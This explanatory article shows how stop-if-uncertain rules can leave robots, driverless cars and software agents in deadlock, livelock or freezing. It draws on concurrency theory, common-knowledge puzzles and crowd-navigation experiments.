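# How Stop-if-Uncertain Rules Leave AI Agents Stuck with People and with Each Other

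## What a stop-if-uncertain rule assumes, and what livelock is

Two people reach a doorway from opposite sides at the same moment, and each stops to let the other through. A second later each steps forward, sees the other moving, and stops again.

Designers give many robots, driverless cars and software agents a *stop-if-uncertain default*, a rule that makes an agent (here, any machine or program that chooses its own actions) halt, wait or ask for help whenever its confidence that acting is safe falls below a set level. The rule works well around stationary objects such as walls, shelves and parked cars, but around people, or other machines that are also watching and waiting, it can cause standstills and loops that no one intended. Computer scientists studied such failures in the 1960s, in computers that competed for tape drives, and most of the vocabulary comes from their field.

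Under the simplest stop-if-uncertain rule, the agent estimates the risk *r* of its next action from its sensor readings. If *r* is below a threshold *θ*, it acts; otherwise it halts or asks. For instance, a delivery robot with a threshold of 1 percent stays put when it estimates a 3 percent chance of bumping into someone.

Engineers like the rule because it is simple and because they can test it by putting a box in the robot's path and seeing whether the robot stops. It also gives people time to step in. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, gives a typical example. A car that drives itself, but only with a person ready to take over, loses one of its radar sensors. It alerts that person to take the wheel and keeps driving for several seconds at reduced speed to allow an orderly handover.

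### The assumptions behind stopping

Stopping when uncertain is safe if being stopped is harmless, waiting brings information or help, and others nearby do not base their own behaviour on the stop. All three assumptions hold for a robot that stops in front of a fallen box in a quiet warehouse aisle, because it blocks no one, a worker will come and move the box, and the box does not react.

Whether a stop on a road is harmless depends on where the vehicle stops. When a vehicle cannot, or should not, continue its trip, the car industry says it should reach a *minimal risk condition*. SAE International defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that a driver or the automated system brings about to lower the risk of a crash. The definition doesn't specify a place, so the vehicle may pull out of the traffic lanes, return to its depot, or simply stop in its current path.

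An analysis from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argues that this is too loose. Suppose a collision with a deer knocks out a car's sensors, so the system can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may then be the best it can do, but the rest of the car still works, and a system with intact sensors would have reached the shoulder. The analysis therefore distinguishes the condition a system can reach from the condition it should be expected to reach, given the vehicle and the road. These are the same when the driveshaft breaks, because no driver could have moved the car. They differ after the deer collision, so the stop in the lane counts as a failure, even if an excusable one. Without this distinction, whatever state the system manages to reach would count as a minimal risk condition, and a system that can stop could never fail to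 achieve one.

Draft United Nations rules, which use the term "mitigated risk condition", have the same gap. SAE (2026) pointed out in a comment that the rules do not require a report when a vehicle reaches that condition in an unsafe place, and do not define an unsafe place.

A car that hesitates at a junction is also stopped in traffic, though it has not reached a minimal risk condition because its trip goes on. The industry group AVSC (2025) has published a taxonomy of stopped conditions for driverless vehicles, and a workshop on it at the Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo (2026) covered both routine and unexpected stops. In 97 percent of 446 rear-end crashes charted by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, another vehicle ran into the automated car. In at least two-thirds of those collisions where the automated system was driving, the car was standing still. The charts show that standing still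 does not keep a car out of crashes, but they do not show that automated cars stop too often, because many of the cars were waiting at red lights, as any driver would, and the charts include no comparison with human drivers.

Waiting helps when time will resolve the uncertainty, such as when a bus blocking the view drives off or a pedestrian finishes crossing. At the doorway, each person is unsure what the other will do, and neither learns much while both stand and wait. Getting help from people also has limits. In *remote assistance*, as SAE International uses the term, a person at a distance gives a driverless vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, while the vehicle continues to do all of the driving. The vehicle stays stopped until the answer arrives, and the wait can grow when a whole fleet needs help at once.

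The assumption that nobody reacts to the halt is the easiest to overlook, because it holds for much of what a robot meets. A pillar stays where it is whether the robot stops or not. A person may take the stop as an invitation to go, or may stop too. If the other party is a machine with the same rule, each machine's halt changes the other's estimate of *r*, and a threshold that engineers tuned on boxes and pillars, which don't react, may never let either machine proceed.

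### Deadlock, livelock and starvation

The people at the doorway can fail to get through in several ways. If each waits for the other to go first, they are in a *deadlock*. If they keep stepping forward and stopping in response to each other, they are in a *livelock*, where both are active but neither makes progress. *Starvation* involves more people: someone who politely lets a steady stream of others through may never get a turn, even though the doorway is in constant use. An observer would notice the deadlock at once, since nothing moves. The livelock is harder to notice because both people are moving, and someone who only counts how many people pass would miss the starvation.

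Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, gives a warehouse example of livelock. Two storage machines head for the same shelf location. Each detects the coming collision and backs away to let the other in, and then both return. If they do this indefinitely, both keep moving but neither finishes its task. Müller reserves the term *oscillation* for cases where the same pattern recurs, as it does here. Machines can also be in livelock without repeating a pattern, making one evasive manoeuvre after another.

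Edward Ashcroft coined the word "livelock" in a 1975 paper, *Proving Assertions About Parallel Programs*, in connection with airline booking systems. In a note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport calls Ashcroft's paper the seminal one on verifying concurrent programs.

Deadlock has an older and more exact theory. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971) named four conditions that must all hold before one can occur. For two robots that meet head-on in a corridor only one robot wide, they come to this:

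- Only one robot can occupy a stretch of corridor at a time (mutual exclusion).
- Each robot keeps the stretch it stands on while it waits for the next one (hold and wait).
- Nothing can force a robot off its stretch (no preemption).
- Each robot waits for the stretch that the other occupies (circular wait).

A deadlock cannot form if any one of the four conditions is removed. Warehouse planners remove one when they make aisles one-way, so that two robots never meet head-on. Another approach is to let deadlocks happen and then clear them, for example by making only one of the robots reverse. If both reverse, wait equally long and drive in again, they block each other again, and they are in a livelock if they keep repeating this.

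The conditions fit the corridor better than the doorway. Two people saying "after you" on either side of an empty doorway hold nothing that the other needs. Each is waiting for a sign from the other. This is closer to what Müller calls a communication deadlock, in which work halts because information fails to arrive. His example is a warehouse worker who waits for instructions that never come. Cautious agents often get stuck in this way, so they can be at a standstill even when they have room to move.

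These failures are usually taught with the dining philosophers puzzle. According to LibreTexts' *Dining Philosopher Problem*, Edsger Dijkstra set it in 1965 as an exam exercise about computers competing for tape drives; Loyola Marymount University's *Dining Philosophers* credits Tony Hoare with the present wording. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, no forks remain and each waits for a neighbour who is also waiting, which is a deadlock. Suppose instead that anyone who cannot get a second fork puts the first one down and tries again a minute later. If they all do this at the same time, they will keep picking up and putting down their forks together and never eat, which is a livelock. Starvation occurs when a philosopher never gets to eat because the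 neighbours on either side eat in turn and never leave both forks free at once. Researchers have since tested language-model agents on the same puzzle.

### Safety and liveness

Not bumping into each other and getting through the door are different kinds of requirement. Computer scientists still use the names Lamport (1977) gave them in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* states that something must happen. They are often shortened to "nothing bad happens" and "something good eventually happens". In Lamport's first example, one program puts messages into a buffer of limited size and another takes them out. The safety property is that the first never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one. His safety proof covers even runs in which one program never takes a step,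 but he notes that a liveness proof has to exclude such runs.

Alpern and Schneider defined the distinction precisely in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it.

- *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite opening part *α* that no continuation can repair: *αβ* lies outside *P* for every *β*.
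- *P* is a liveness property if every finite opening part *α* has at least one continuation *β* such that *αβ* lies in *P*.

Once the two people have collided, nothing they do later will undo it. But however long they have dithered, they could still get through.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. One example is the requirement that both people get through and never touch. Its safety part is "they never touch", the smallest safety property that contains the whole requirement. Its liveness part admits every run except those in which they never touch but someone never gets through. Only the runs the designer wanted satisfy both parts. A designer who specifies only "never touch" has left out the liveness part.

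An agent that never moves meets that half. It never drives into anything or enters an occupied doorway, but it also never arrives anywhere. Lamport's 2024 tutorial *Liveness* makes the same point about programs that must take turns in a "critical section", a piece of code that only one of them may run at a time. The programs satisfy this rule trivially if none of them ever enters the section. The documentation of P, a language for modelling computer systems, gives the example of a system that drops every request and so passes every correctness check, unless someone also checks that it answers.

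The newsletter Computer Things goes further, claiming that a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties. This is a little too strong, because Alpern and Schneider count freedom from deadlock as a safety property, and two motionless agents at a doorway violate it. The claim holds for prohibitions on the agent's own movements, such as "do not collide", though even then another car may run into the agent from behind. A motionless agent fails every liveness property that requires it to get through.

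Livelock is harder to prove than deadlock. A deadlock is a state, and an engineer can identify when it began. But two people who have blocked each other in a doorway ten times could still get through on the eleventh try. An engineer can therefore use a finite log to prove that a collision or a deadlock occurred, but proving a livelock also requires knowing the rules that the parties follow and showing that these rules will keep them in the loop.

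Lamport's tutorial also distinguishes a weaker and a stronger requirement for progress. The weaker one is that whenever some process is trying to get in, some process eventually does, which rules out deadlock and livelock. The stronger one is that every process trying to get in eventually does, which also rules out starvation. A simple lock in the tutorial meets only the weaker requirement: a checking program finds a run in which one process waits forever while others go in and out. The entrance keeps opening but never stays open. Weak fairness, as Lamport calls it, guarantees a process its turn only if the entrance stays open until the process moves. Strong fairness guarantees a turn even if the entrance keeps opening and closing. A cautious robot facing a stream of pedestrians has much the same trouble as the waiting process, since gaps keep appearing but each one closes before the robot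 is confident enough to use it.

A requirement that something happen "eventually" sets no deadline. Lamport points out that adding one, even a billion years away, makes the requirement a safety property, because a finite record can show that the deadline was missed. "Clear the doorway within thirty seconds" is therefore a safety property. An agent that stays still in the doorway violates it, and engineers can test for this by timing the agent.

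## How two cautious parties block each other

Two agents can miss a thirty-second deadline at a doorway even when both work as their designers intended. A designer can prevent a deadlock there by adding a timer that makes an agent try again after it has waited long enough. But if both agents have such a timer, the deadlock may turn into a livelock.

### A timer model

Suppose agents A and B stand on either side of a doorway that only one can use at a time. Each halts when it sees the other move, and starts again once both have stood still for a set pause, *a* seconds for A and *b* seconds for B. Each agent needs a reaction time *d* to notice that the other has started, because its camera has to record some movement and its software has to process the images before it brakes. The pause includes the time it takes to notice a stop. Getting through the doorway takes longer than 2*d*, so a brief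 false start does not get either agent through.

Say that both have just halted, at time zero, and that A has the shorter pause. The next few seconds go like this:

1. A starts to move at time *a*.
2. B cannot notice this before *a* + *d*.
3. If B's pause lasts at least that long, B sees A moving and stays put, and A goes through.
4. If B's pause ends sooner, B starts too. B sees A and halts at *a* + *d*, A sees B and halts at *b* + *d*, and once both are still their timers start again from zero.

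The same holds if B has the shorter pause. The agents therefore make a false start exactly when their pauses differ by less than *d*, and they repeat it forever if the pauses never change.

Suppose two identical machines each have a pause of 2 seconds and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds. Both start at 2 seconds, halt at 2.5, start again at 4.5, and repeat this loop indefinitely, with 24 false starts a minute. Machines with slightly different pauses, such as 2.0 and 2.4 seconds, also stay in the loop.

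In the next case, a person takes the place of one machine. The person has the same reaction time, but their pause on each attempt is equally likely to be any length between 1 and 4 seconds.

| Person's pause | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 seconds | The person goes first | 1/6 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 seconds | Both start, and both halt | 1/3 |
| 2.5 to 4 seconds | The machine goes first | 1/2 |

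If each attempt has a 1/3 chance of a false start, an encounter has on average (1/3) ÷ (2/3), or 0.5, false starts before someone gets through. One encounter in 27 begins with three false starts in a row. The loop ends because the person's timing is irregular. Random back-off copies this irregularity by making a machine wait a randomly chosen time before it tries again.

Doubling the reaction time *d* to 1 second raises the chance of a false start to 2/3 and the expected number of false starts to 2, four times as many as before. A longer pause also helps with people. A machine that waits 5 seconds never makes a false start with this person, who always starts at least a second earlier. But two such machines still block each other forever, and an engineer who tested the machine only with people would not discover this.

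The timing rule also matters. If each agent counts its pause from the moment the other stops, rather than from the moment both are still, a difference between their pauses adds up from one cycle to the next. Agents with pauses of 2.0 and 2.2 seconds start 0.2 seconds apart, then 0.4, then 0.6. The last gap is longer than the reaction time, so the agent with the shorter pause gets through on the third try. Agents with identical pauses stay in the loop under either rule.

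### Why identical machines stay in step

The trouble with identical machines arises with any deterministic rule, meaning one that always gives the same output for the same input, and not just with timers. Halpern and Moses (1990) note in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that the internal state of a deterministic processor depends only on its history, provided that there are no failures and no outside inputs. Two processors with the same history are therefore in the same state.

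In the doorway case, let *s*(*t*) be an agent's internal state at step *t* and *o*(*t*) what it observes. The agent's action is *g*(*s*(*t*)), and its next state is *f*(*s*(*t*), *o*(*t*)). Suppose that A and B share the same *f* and *g*, start in the same state and stand in mirror-image positions. They take the same first action. Each sees the other do the same thing it is doing, so their observations match, and so do their next states. The same argument applies to every later step, so the two agents always act alike. They can't clear the doorway, because that requires one to go while the other waits.

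A cleverer rule does not help if both agents follow it. If A predicts that B will wait and so goes ahead, B will predict the same about A and go ahead too.

Müller opens his dissertation with a much older case, which the philosopher al-Ghazālī described around 1095. A thirsty man with two equally good glasses of water cannot take either unless one seems prettier, lighter or nearer to his right hand. The doorway case differs in that two identical agents have to choose different options, but in both cases even a trivial difference would be enough to end the deadlock. Computer scientists use the term *symmetry breaking* for anything that makes two parties in the same position act differently.

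Two walkers who follow the same rule can pass each other on a wide pavement if the rule includes a side, such as "step to your right." Identical rules cause trouble only where the two parties have to do different things, as in a doorway or a narrow corridor, where one must wait while the other goes through.

Two people at a door nearly always differ in some way that decides who goes first. One arrives earlier, stands closer, is carrying a heavy box or is less patient. In the timer model, such differences matter only if they make one party start at least *d* before the other. Copies of one program have the same pause, threshold and reaction time. A false start also erases any lead one had on arrival, because both then stop and restart their timers at the same moment.

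Real machines always differ slightly: their cameras pick up different images, their clocks drift, and a wheel may slip. These differences can end a loop, but a few milliseconds have little effect when the reaction time is half a second, and an engineer who relies on them cannot predict how long the loop will last. It is safer to build in a difference, through random back-off or an agreed order of priority.

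### Waiting for certainty

So far, the agents have only watched each other move. If they exchange signals instead, an agent that must be certain what the other will do before it acts can still get stuck, even if every signal arrives.

Halpern and Moses show why with the coordinated attack problem, a puzzle they credit to a 1978 work by Gray. It has four premises:

- Two divisions of an army are camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley below. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses.
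- The generals have no plan at the outset, and if no message arrives, neither attacks.
- Neither general attacks unless he is sure that the other will attack with him.
- The generals can communicate only through a messenger, who normally needs an hour to cross and may lose his way or fall into enemy hands.

Suppose the messenger happens to get through every time. General A sends word to attack at dawn, and General B receives it. But A does not know that it arrived, so he will not attack yet. B realises this and sends an acknowledgement. A receives it, but B does not know that it arrived, so B will not attack until A acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on.

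The proof that this never ends relies on counting the messages that arrive before the attack. If none arrive, neither general attacks. Suppose that *k* messages are not enough for an attack but *k* + 1 are. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the other must attack even if the message did not arrive. That means *k* messages were enough, which contradicts the assumption. So any rules that guarantee that neither division attacks alone also guarantee that neither ever attacks. Even if the generals need not attack at the same time, no rules can guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will, unless neither ever attacks.

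The generals lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses prove that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack, while each delivered message adds at most one of these levels of knowledge. But common knowledge can exist without messages. One of their examples is the meaning of a red traffic light, which is common knowledge among licensed drivers because they learned it before they met at a junction.

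A doorway is easier than the valley in one respect, because an agent that waits at a door usually risks little, whereas attacking alone is dangerous for either general. If A signals that it will wait as long as necessary, B can go as soon as the signal arrives, and A needs no reply. The generals' problem returns if A's offer has a time limit, as it does when A is a cautious machine with a timer. Suppose A will start moving again if it concludes that B missed the signal. B has seen the signal but cannot tell whether A knows this, so B waits for a sign that A is still holding back.

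#### When high probability is enough

The usual reply is that nobody should insist on certainty. Halpern and Moses themselves point out that if messengers are reliable enough, the generals can make it very likely, though not certain, that neither attacks alone. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, analyze a version in which only the first general learns whether the enemy is prepared. A successful attack is worth 1 to the generals, a failed one is worth −*M*, and each messenger fails to arrive with probability *ε*. If *ε* is small, the best plan is for the first general to attack whenever he knows that the enemy is unprepared, and for the second to attack whenever he has received at least one message. An attack then fails only if the first message is lost.

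Attacking is worthwhile for a general if his confidence that the other will join him is at least *M*/(*M* + 1). This is a stop-if-uncertain rule with a threshold *θ* of 1/(*M* + 1). The delivery robot with a 1 percent threshold behaves as if a failed attempt were 99 times as bad as a successful one is good. If signals fail once in 200 times, that robot can act on a single signal, but it would never act if its designer set *θ* to zero.

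A threshold above zero is not always enough, as Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989). Two players face one of two possible situations, and only one of them learns which. In the ordinary situation, a cautious action is the only sensible choice. In the other, both would gain if both took a bolder action, but a player who takes it alone loses heavily. In that second situation, the informed player's computer sends the other a message. The computers then automatically confirm every message they receive, including confirmations, until one is lost.

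In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, the informed player is Lizzi, the other is Joanna, and the ordinary situation has a probability of 51 percent. With an illustrative 1 percent chance of losing each message, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. If Joanna receives nothing, either the situation is ordinary (51 percent) or Lizzi's message went astray (0.49 percent). Joanna is 99 percent sure that it is ordinary, so she chooses the cautious action.
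2. If Lizzi's computer has sent a message and received no confirmation, either the message went astray (1 percent) or it arrived and the confirmation did not (0.99 percent). The first is slightly more likely, and in that case Joanna is cautious. Lizzi therefore sees a more than even chance of acting alone, and is cautious too.
3. If Joanna's computer has sent a confirmation but received no reply to it, she has the same reason to think that Lizzi is in the position just described. She is cautious as well.

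The same argument applies after any number of messages, so the players never take the bolder action, even after a hundred confirmations. At each step the chance of acting alone is at least 1/(2 − *ε*), which is more than one half. A stop-if-uncertain agent with a threshold of 1 percent, or even 40 percent, would not take the bolder action. More reliable messages do not help, because a player waiting for the next message always compares two rare failures of nearly equal probability.

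Morris and Shin trace much of the problem to the automatic confirmations. If the first player sends one message and neither side expects a reply, the sender can be 99 percent sure that it arrived, and both can act. When players expect confirmations, a missing one raises doubt, and eventually one will be missing. The paradox also depends on each player deciding only when the moment comes and preferring that the other run the risk. If they can commit to a rule in advance, or if both suffer equally when one acts alone, they can coordinate with high probability. A company that programs both machines can commit them to such a rule, but it can't commit a pedestrian or a competitor's vehicle.

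Small delays cause the same problem as lost messages. In another example from Morris and Shin, every message arrives but is equally likely to arrive at once or after a short delay, and the generals have no synchronised clocks. If both follow orders to go immediately, one acts alone for no longer than the delay. But suppose each general follows his own interests and suffers a heavy loss for every second he acts alone. The first then waits longer than the second plans to, in case the message came late, while the second waits at least as long as the first. No pair of waiting times meets both conditions, so in the only equilibrium, neither ever starts.

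People, however, do not usually get stuck like this. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) cites several experiments with close variants of the attack problem, in which many people acted after a limited number of messages. Lederman considers this rational, and attributes the paradox to the assumption that the generals have common belief in each other's rationality. Without that assumption, a general who has received a few messages can conclude that any sensible person in the other camp would attack by now, and attack himself. This gives some reason to expect that people will avoid getting stuck. It gives less reason to expect the same of two copies of a program if each assumes that the other follows exactly the same strict rule, because that is close to the assumption Lederman wants to drop.

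### Robots that dance, and people who give way

The roboticist Alan Winfield observed a loop of this kind in simulated robots, which he describes in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018). Each robot has a "consequence engine", a built-in simulator that predicts whether the robot's possible next moves would lead to a collision. The engine worked well in an earlier experiment, in which one robot with the engine had to get down a corridor among five simpler robots that only avoided obstacles. The engine modelled the others as moving straight ahead unless something was in their way, and updated its information about them every half second. The robot's journey was slightly longer, but none of the others came within its safety distance.

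In the pedestrian experiment, two robots with the same engine approached each other head-on. Each again assumed that the other would continue on its course, but this time the other was also making predictions. In four of five runs they passed without difficulty, usually because one turned first. In the fifth, each wrongly predicted that the other would go straight, so both turned at the same moment and into each other's way. They then did a brief "dance", like two people on a pavement, before they got past.

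The robots danced somewhat less often in later runs, in 10% to 20% of trials, according to Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* (2018), also by Winfield. In one dance, each robot had to turn five times before they could pass. The robots set off in slightly random directions, and Winfield thinks this almost certainly explains why only some trials went wrong. That fits the symmetry argument, since a large enough difference at the start would let one robot turn first. He had not yet worked out what ended the dances.

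These results came from simulation, and Winfield had only just got the experiment running on real robots. The robots he describes did get past each other, so this was not a true livelock. Still, the results show that two machines can get in each other's way even when both have working sensors and a reasonable method of prediction. The method was accurate enough when only one robot used it, but when both did, each acted on a forecast that the other's reaction made false.

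The difficulty is different with people, because they do not treat a robot as they would another pedestrian. In *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?* (Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues, 2017), seven volunteers walked across a gymnasium while a robot 1.42 metres tall crossed their path at a normal walking speed. The researchers timed the robot's start so that it would reach the crossing point within 0.6 seconds of the walker. It then drove straight ahead at constant speed and did not react to the person.

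At each moment, the researchers calculated who would pass first, and by what distance, if neither changed course. In 43 percent of the 243 trials, the person was ahead at the start and passed first, and in 28 percent the person was behind and gave way. In the remaining 29 percent, the person would have passed first but slowed down or turned to let the robot through. No one who was due to pass second went first. People tended to keep their lead if they were on course to clear the robot by about 0.8 metres or more, and to give it up if the margin was smaller.

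Walkers who gave up the lead also adjusted more, changing their predicted passing distance by a median of 0.90 metres, against 0.46 metres for those who were behind from the start. Earlier studies found that when two people cross, observers can predict with 95 percent confidence who will go first while the walkers are still 2.5 metres from the crossing point, before either has adjusted. Vassallo and colleagues suggest that passing in front of the robot felt more dangerous. The volunteers did not know how it worked or where it was going, had little experience with robots, and could see that it was heavy and made of metal.

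This deference caused no delay in the gymnasium because the robot always kept going. A robot with a stop-if-uncertain rule might detect the person slowing down, be unable to determine what the person intends, and stop as well. The person, who was ahead and could have walked on, would then be standing in front of a stationary robot. Vassallo and colleagues raise a related worry, that a robot that tries to cooperate could cancel out the person's avoidance manoeuvre. Their experiment could not test this because the robot never reacted to the person, so the two could not get into a loop. It also had only seven volunteers, too few to show how common such deference is.

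## How uncertainty about people rules out every route

The loops described so far arise because two parties react to each other. In complex enough surroundings, a robot can also get stuck on its own, while the people around it keep moving, because its planner (the software that chooses its route) predicts that every way forward might lead to a collision. The robot then halts or makes needless detours. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the robot*. In his doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) adds that a usable path typically still exists.

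### How the free space disappears

Planners that freeze usually predict each pedestrian's movement separately, as if nobody would react to the robot. They start from a person's current position and speed and assume the person will keep moving in much the same way. People turn and change pace, so the prediction is a region rather than a point, and the region grows the further ahead the planner predicts. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, adds uncertainty at every step and reduces it only when a new measurement arrives. A forecast has no new measurements to use, so its uncertainty keeps growing.

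Suppose a robot 0.5 metres wide drives along a corridor 4 metres wide. Two people, each 0.5 metres wide, walk towards it side by side. The middle of one person's body is 1 metre from the left wall and the middle of the other's is 1 metre from the right wall, so the gap between them is 1.5 metres. They will meet the robot in three seconds.

The planner predicts that both people will walk straight ahead, but allows for sideways drift with a standard deviation *σ* that grows by 0.1 metres for each second into the future. It permits at most a 1 percent chance of touching either person. If the drift is normally distributed, the robot's centre must stay at least 0.5 + 2.33*σ* metres from each person's predicted position.

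| Time ahead | *σ* | Distance to keep from each person | Free strip for the middle of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 m | 0.50 m | 1.00 m |
| 1 second | 0.1 m | 0.73 m | 0.53 m |
| 2 seconds | 0.2 m | 0.97 m | 0.07 m |
| 3 seconds | 0.3 m | 1.20 m | none |

The routes along the walls close even sooner, after about one second. At three seconds, the best route through the middle has a 4.8 percent risk of touching each person, nearly five times the limit. The planner counts standing still as safe, so the robot stops in front of a gap three times its width.

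With only two people, the delay is short, because the gap reappears once they are a second away and the planner no longer has to predict as far ahead. In a steady crowd, another pair is always three seconds away, so the delay continues.

### Why better predictions are not enough

If the growing regions cause the freeze, engineers can try to shrink them by modelling how people walk more accurately or by capping the uncertainty. Trautman describes a method by Du Toit and Burdick that holds the spread at the size of the measurement error, because the robot will have new measurements before it reaches anyone. In the corridor, holding *σ* at 0.1 metres would always keep a strip half a metre wide open, so the robot could go.

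Trautman argues that such repairs work only up to a certain crowd density. He imagines a planner that knows every pedestrian's future path exactly. Let *c* be the cost of a robot path *f*, made up of its length plus penalties for colliding with anyone. If *n* pedestrians will follow the known paths *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, the lowest cost the planner can achieve is

*J* = min over *f* of *c*(*f*, *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ).

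As *n* grows, the floor stays the same size, so the known paths fill more of it and *J* rises without limit. Adding uncertainty can only raise *J* further, because it spreads each person's possible positions over a larger part of the floor.

In the corridor, too, five people walking abreast and evenly spaced leave gaps of 0.3 metres, which are too narrow for the robot even if *σ* is zero. A person coming the other way would still get through, because someone would turn a shoulder or step aside.

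The "perfect" knowledge in Trautman's argument covers only paths that stay the same whatever the robot does. A forecast that included people's reactions would show them moving to open a gap. He is therefore criticizing predictions that treat people as independent of the robot, not prediction in general. The argument also doesn't specify the crowd density at which the planner stops finding a route, which depends on the robot's size and how people are walking.

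People make room for one another. Trautman used more than eight minutes of video, filmed from above a doorway at ETH Zurich, in which groups walked through each other. In one scene, people heading down towards the door spread out to let a pedestrian through the middle. He gave two planners the same start and goal as ten pedestrians in the video. The planner that didn't model cooperation usually went around the outside of the crowd, and its paths averaged 403 pixels, against 378 for the real pedestrians. The planner that modelled people making room averaged 370. The test measured only whether a planner could predict gaps that people had opened for a pedestrian, so it could not show that anyone would make room for a robot.

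### Predicting the robot and the crowd together

The planner that foresaw the gap uses *interacting Gaussian processes*. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole paths, here one for each person and one for the robot, which treats smooth paths as likelier than jagged ones. Trautman and Krause joined these separate distributions into one. Let *f*₀ be the robot's path, *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ the paths of *n* people, and *z* everything the sensors have measured so far. Then

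*p*(*f*₀, *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ | *z*) = (1/*Z*) · *ψ*(*f*₀, …, *f*ₙ) · *p*(*f*₀ | *z*) · *p*(*f*₁ | *z*) ⋯ *p*(*f*ₙ | *z*).

In words, a set of paths is likely if each path is plausible by itself and no two of them come too close. The factor *Z* only makes the probabilities add up to one. The interaction term *ψ* measures closeness. It multiplies together, for every pair of parties and every moment, the quantity

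1 − *s* · exp(−*D*² / 2*h*²),

where *D* is the distance between the two, *h* sets the safety margin and *s*, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model penalises closeness. With *s* at 0.99 and *h* at half a metre, for example, the quantity is 0.01 if two parties occupy the same spot, 0.40 at half a metre and 0.87 at one metre. At two metres it is practically 1, so the pair no longer affects each other.

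The planner repeats four steps:

1. It draws many possible paths for each person and for the robot.
2. It combines them into sets and weighs each set by *ψ*.
3. It picks the likeliest set, and the robot takes the first step of its own path in that set.
4. It takes new measurements and starts again.

In the corridor, the model now gives a high weight to sets of paths in which both people drift outwards while the robot drives through the middle, so the planner finds a route. The robot does what the model predicts a person in the crowd would do in its place.

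Trautman also considered a model in which everyone gives way to whatever path the robot chooses. He rejected it because it would make a robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. In the joint model neither side has priority, and the robot's predicted path also bends to make room for people.

### The cafeteria experiments

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), Trautman, Ma and colleagues reported testing these planners in 488 runs over about three months in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. A wheeled robot had to cross 6 metres of floor between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain, at no more than 0.3 metres per second, while people fetched their lunch. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd, and the planners received data on the five people most likely to collide with the robot. At the busiest times there was about one person per square metre, so people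 were nearly shoulder to shoulder.

An operator followed the robot within a few metres and stopped it if it came within 1 metre of a person and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. Those runs counted as unsafe. The noncooperative planner, which predicted each person separately, was unsafe in 63 percent of 126 runs. The basic cooperative planner was unsafe in 28 percent of 89 runs. A version that also modelled where people might be heading, such as the pizza counter, was unsafe in 19 percent of 108 runs.

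The noncooperative planner failed mostly by taking detours, which Trautman and Krause count as part of the freezing problem. It found no safe path through the crowd, so the robot crept along the edges of the area, where it could not steer precisely enough to avoid collisions.

A third kind of planner came closest to a plain stop-if-uncertain rule. It resembled the "dynamic window" method, which many robots use to choose a safe speed from moment to moment. It drove straight towards the goal at the highest speed it judged safe, and stopped if it judged no speed safe. It always satisfied the safety property, but above 0.55 people per square metre it failed the liveness property, because it stopped making progress and waited for the crowd to thin out.

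Trautman and colleagues also had six people steer the robot by remote control over 85 runs, and report that the best cooperative planner had comparable travel times at densities near one person per square metre. The remote drivers never needed an emergency stop, but the planner was unsafe in all five of its runs at the highest densities, above roughly 0.8 people per square metre. Five runs are few, but the trend at lower densities is consistent with this result.

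Two features of the experiment may have affected the results. Trautman, who had developed the cooperative planner, was also the operator who decided when to stop the robot, and his presence probably influenced the crowd. The robot's appearance also mattered, because people can make room only for a robot they have seen. In its first form, with a laptop on top, people hardly noticed it in a crowd, so the researchers built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

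### Freezing in recent research

Newer planners handle denser crowds, at least in simulation, but researchers still report freezing. *TASC* (2026), a paper on service robots in crowds, describes the problem in almost the same terms as Trautman and Krause did in 2010.

Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, simulated a robot in a 3-by-3-metre space with 11 to 21 pedestrians, up to 2.3 per square metre. One method they tested was ORCA, a widely used rule under which each party makes half of the avoiding movement. ORCA had the exact position and velocity of everyone present, but the share of its runs that reached the goal without a collision still fell from 95 to 75 percent as the crowd grew, and the robot spent more of its time frozen. This fits Trautman's point that precise information about people doesn't give the robot more room to move.

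Zhang and colleagues' own planner, which learned by trial and error, was frozen less than 1 percent of the time, and 86 percent of its runs in the densest crowd were free of collisions. During training, it lost points for coming close to people, but the penalty shrank as more people gathered around it. Without this adjustment, 80 percent of runs in the densest crowd were free of collisions. The planner thus learned to accept being closer to people in crowded places, much as if an engineer had raised the risk threshold *θ* there. It reached its goal in over 98 percent of runs, so it also arrived in most of the 14 percent in which it touched people.

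Another approach is to follow people who are going the same way. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a planner, HiCrowd, to join groups whose speed and direction suit its goal. In one simulated scene, the straight route looked clear, but a dense group was approaching from beyond the robot's 5-metre sensing range. ORCA and a planner that headed directly for the goal drove into the group and froze. HiCrowd took a detour behind people walking the same way and arrived first.

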